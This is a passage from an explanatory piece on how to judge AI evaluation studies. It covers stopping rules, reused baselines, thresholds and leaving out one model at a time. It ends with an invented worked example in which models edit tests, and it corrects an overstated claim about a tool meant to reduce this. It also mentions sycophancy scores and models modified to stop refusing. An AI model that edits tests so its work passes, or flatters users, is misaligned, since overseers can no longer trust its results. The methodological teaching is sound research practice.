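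Li and Li write that this choice "is legitimate and it is not blind". They made it before the final test, so it doesn't bias their estimates for the kind of error they kept. It would have biased a general comparison of the two interventions, but they don't make one. In the final test, their own method did better on two of the three models, and without the disclosure a reader might have taken this as a sign that it was better overall. Testing both kinds of error would have been more informative, but narrowing the claim was enough to make it accurate.

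A decision to continue an experiment can also depend on data that the researchers later discard. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two models with versions modified to stop them refusing requests. The models had to predict whether share prices would rise or fall. Fafuła planned to start with 20 large companies and add 40 medium-sized ones only if at least one of three main measures showed an effect. The modified models predicted rises more often, so Fafuła added the medium-sized companies. It then turned out that a faulty template had garbled the instructions to the modified Gemma model.

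Fafuła discarded that model's run, repeated it with the correct template, and checked whether the decision to continue still held. In the clean data, the modified Gemma predicted rises 14.3 percentage points more often than the original, a stronger effect than before, so the experiment would have continued anyway. If the clean data had shown no effect on any measure, the predictions for the 40 companies would still have been usable, but Fafuła would have had to report them as an unplanned extension. Discarding data after seeing a result is often suspicious, but here others can verify that the instructions were faulty, and the clean data led to the same decision.

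The next check is whether the control was rerun for the follow-up. Fafuła reran only the modified Gemma and reused the earlier runs of the original. This is much safer than reusing a first-round baseline in the invented study, because Fafuła hadn't chosen the original model for an extreme result. Fafuła also ran both versions from downloaded weights, so no provider could have updated the original between runs.

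If the researchers reused first-round runs in the main estimate, the reader should look for the result without them. Fafuła's main figures combine the original companies with 40 added in the second phase. In this combined group, the modified models predicted rises more often, by 12.2 points for Gemma and 7.4 points for Qwen. For the 40 added companies alone, the differences are 11.1 and 8.2 points, so the effect doesn't depend on the data that triggered the second phase. But both phases cover the same 18 weeks, so the second doesn't test whether the effect holds in a different period.

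When a finding depends on a threshold, it helps to see the results at other thresholds. Fafuła had predicted that the original models would express low confidence, defined as 0.45 or less, more often than the modified ones. Hardly any predictions from any of the models had confidence that low. After seeing this, Fafuła tried 0.60 and found the opposite for Gemma, where 30% of the modified model's predictions had low confidence, compared with 16% of the original's. Fafuła reports both thresholds and treats the initial prediction as unconfirmed.

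A threshold can also determine which models take part. Li and Li did not continue with their eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, because it had 29 suitable examples and the minimum was 30. The model would have qualified under 17 of the 30 other ways they divided the data. Readers should therefore regard it as untested, not as a failure of the method.

Finally, the reader should ask whether the result still holds when any one model is left out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the paper behind the post on safety benchmarks, measured how scaffolds (software that organises a model's work into steps) affect safety scores. The researcher had built the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models tested and scored highest. Leaving out Opus reduced the data from 62,808 observations to 52,340 but didn't change the main conclusions. The paper's main set of checks also included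 versions without DeepSeek.

But other models could matter too. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a scaffold that divides each task among several calls to the model improved the average score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by a little over 2 points. Llama 4 improved by 18.8 points, while Opus got worse by 16.8. The average would have improved by about 6 points without Opus, but fallen by about 1 point without Llama 4. It is therefore best to recompute the average without each model in turn, including those that nobody suspects.

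Removing models can't reveal a mistake that affects every version of the analysis. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a correction to the uncertainty estimates in its main checks, after which 13 of 54 comparisons changed from non-significant to significant. Eleven of the 13 showed a decrease in safety.

Rankings can depend on far less than one model's data. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena was enough to change the top model when the votes were chosen for their effect on the ranking. Removing the same number at random would rarely do this, but the result suggests that readers shouldn't attach much importance to which of two close models comes first.

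### A flawed report and its corrected claim

Suppose another team studies the same fourteen models and publishes this claim: "A reporting tool cuts test editing in frontier models by more than half, from 55% to 25%. It worked in every model we tested."

The main text gives results for models A, B, C and E, which it calls "models with substantial test editing". An appendix adds model D and some new control runs, which the team did only to check its software.

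| Model | First round, out of 20 | New control, out of 50 | With the tool, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 40 | 22 |
| B | 11 | 22 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| D | 7 | 16 | 17 |
| E | 7 | 12 | 7 |

The team says in a footnote that it excluded D because D "did not respond to the tool".

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many models did the team test? | Fourteen in the first round and five with the tool, but the claim uses only four. |
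| Who chose them, and when? | The team chose five after the first round, without a stated rule. It dropped D after seeing the results with the tool. |
| Did the team use a fresh control? | No. It had one but left it out of the claim. |
| Did it reuse first-round runs? | Yes. The 55% is the first-round rate of the four models. |
| Does the result survive a different threshold? | Only in part. D and E had the same first-round count, so no threshold keeps E and drops D. A lower threshold would add F and G, which the team never ran with the tool. |
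| Does it survive the removal of any one model? | Yes, but the effect is much smaller without A. |

With the fresh control, the rate in the four models fell from 46% to 25%, a reduction of 21 points instead of 30. With D included, it fell from 43% to 27%, or about 16 points. Nearly half of the claimed reduction therefore came from reusing the old baseline and leaving out D. Removing A as well leaves a reduction of 11.5 points. Without the new control runs in the appendix, the reader could have concluded only that the true reduction was probably smaller than 30 points, or tried one of the corrections for reused data.

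The team could replace its claim with this one:

> On one program, a reporting tool reduced test editing from 43% to 27% on average in five models from three developers. The reduction averaged 16 points (95% interval 9 to 24) and ranged from 36 points in model A to none visible in model D. The team chose these five from fourteen models because each had edited the tests in at least 7 of 20 earlier runs. It did not try the tool on the other nine.

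The interval accounts only for random variation between runs of these five models on this program. The average reduction on other programs could easily fall outside it.
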